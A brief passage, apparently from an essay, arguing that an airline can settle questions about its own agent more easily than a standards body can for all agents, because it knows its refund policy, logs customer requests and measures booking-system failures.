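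An airline can settle these questions for its own agent more easily than a standards body can for all agents. It knows its refund policy, keeps logs of its customers' requests and can measure how often its booking system fails.
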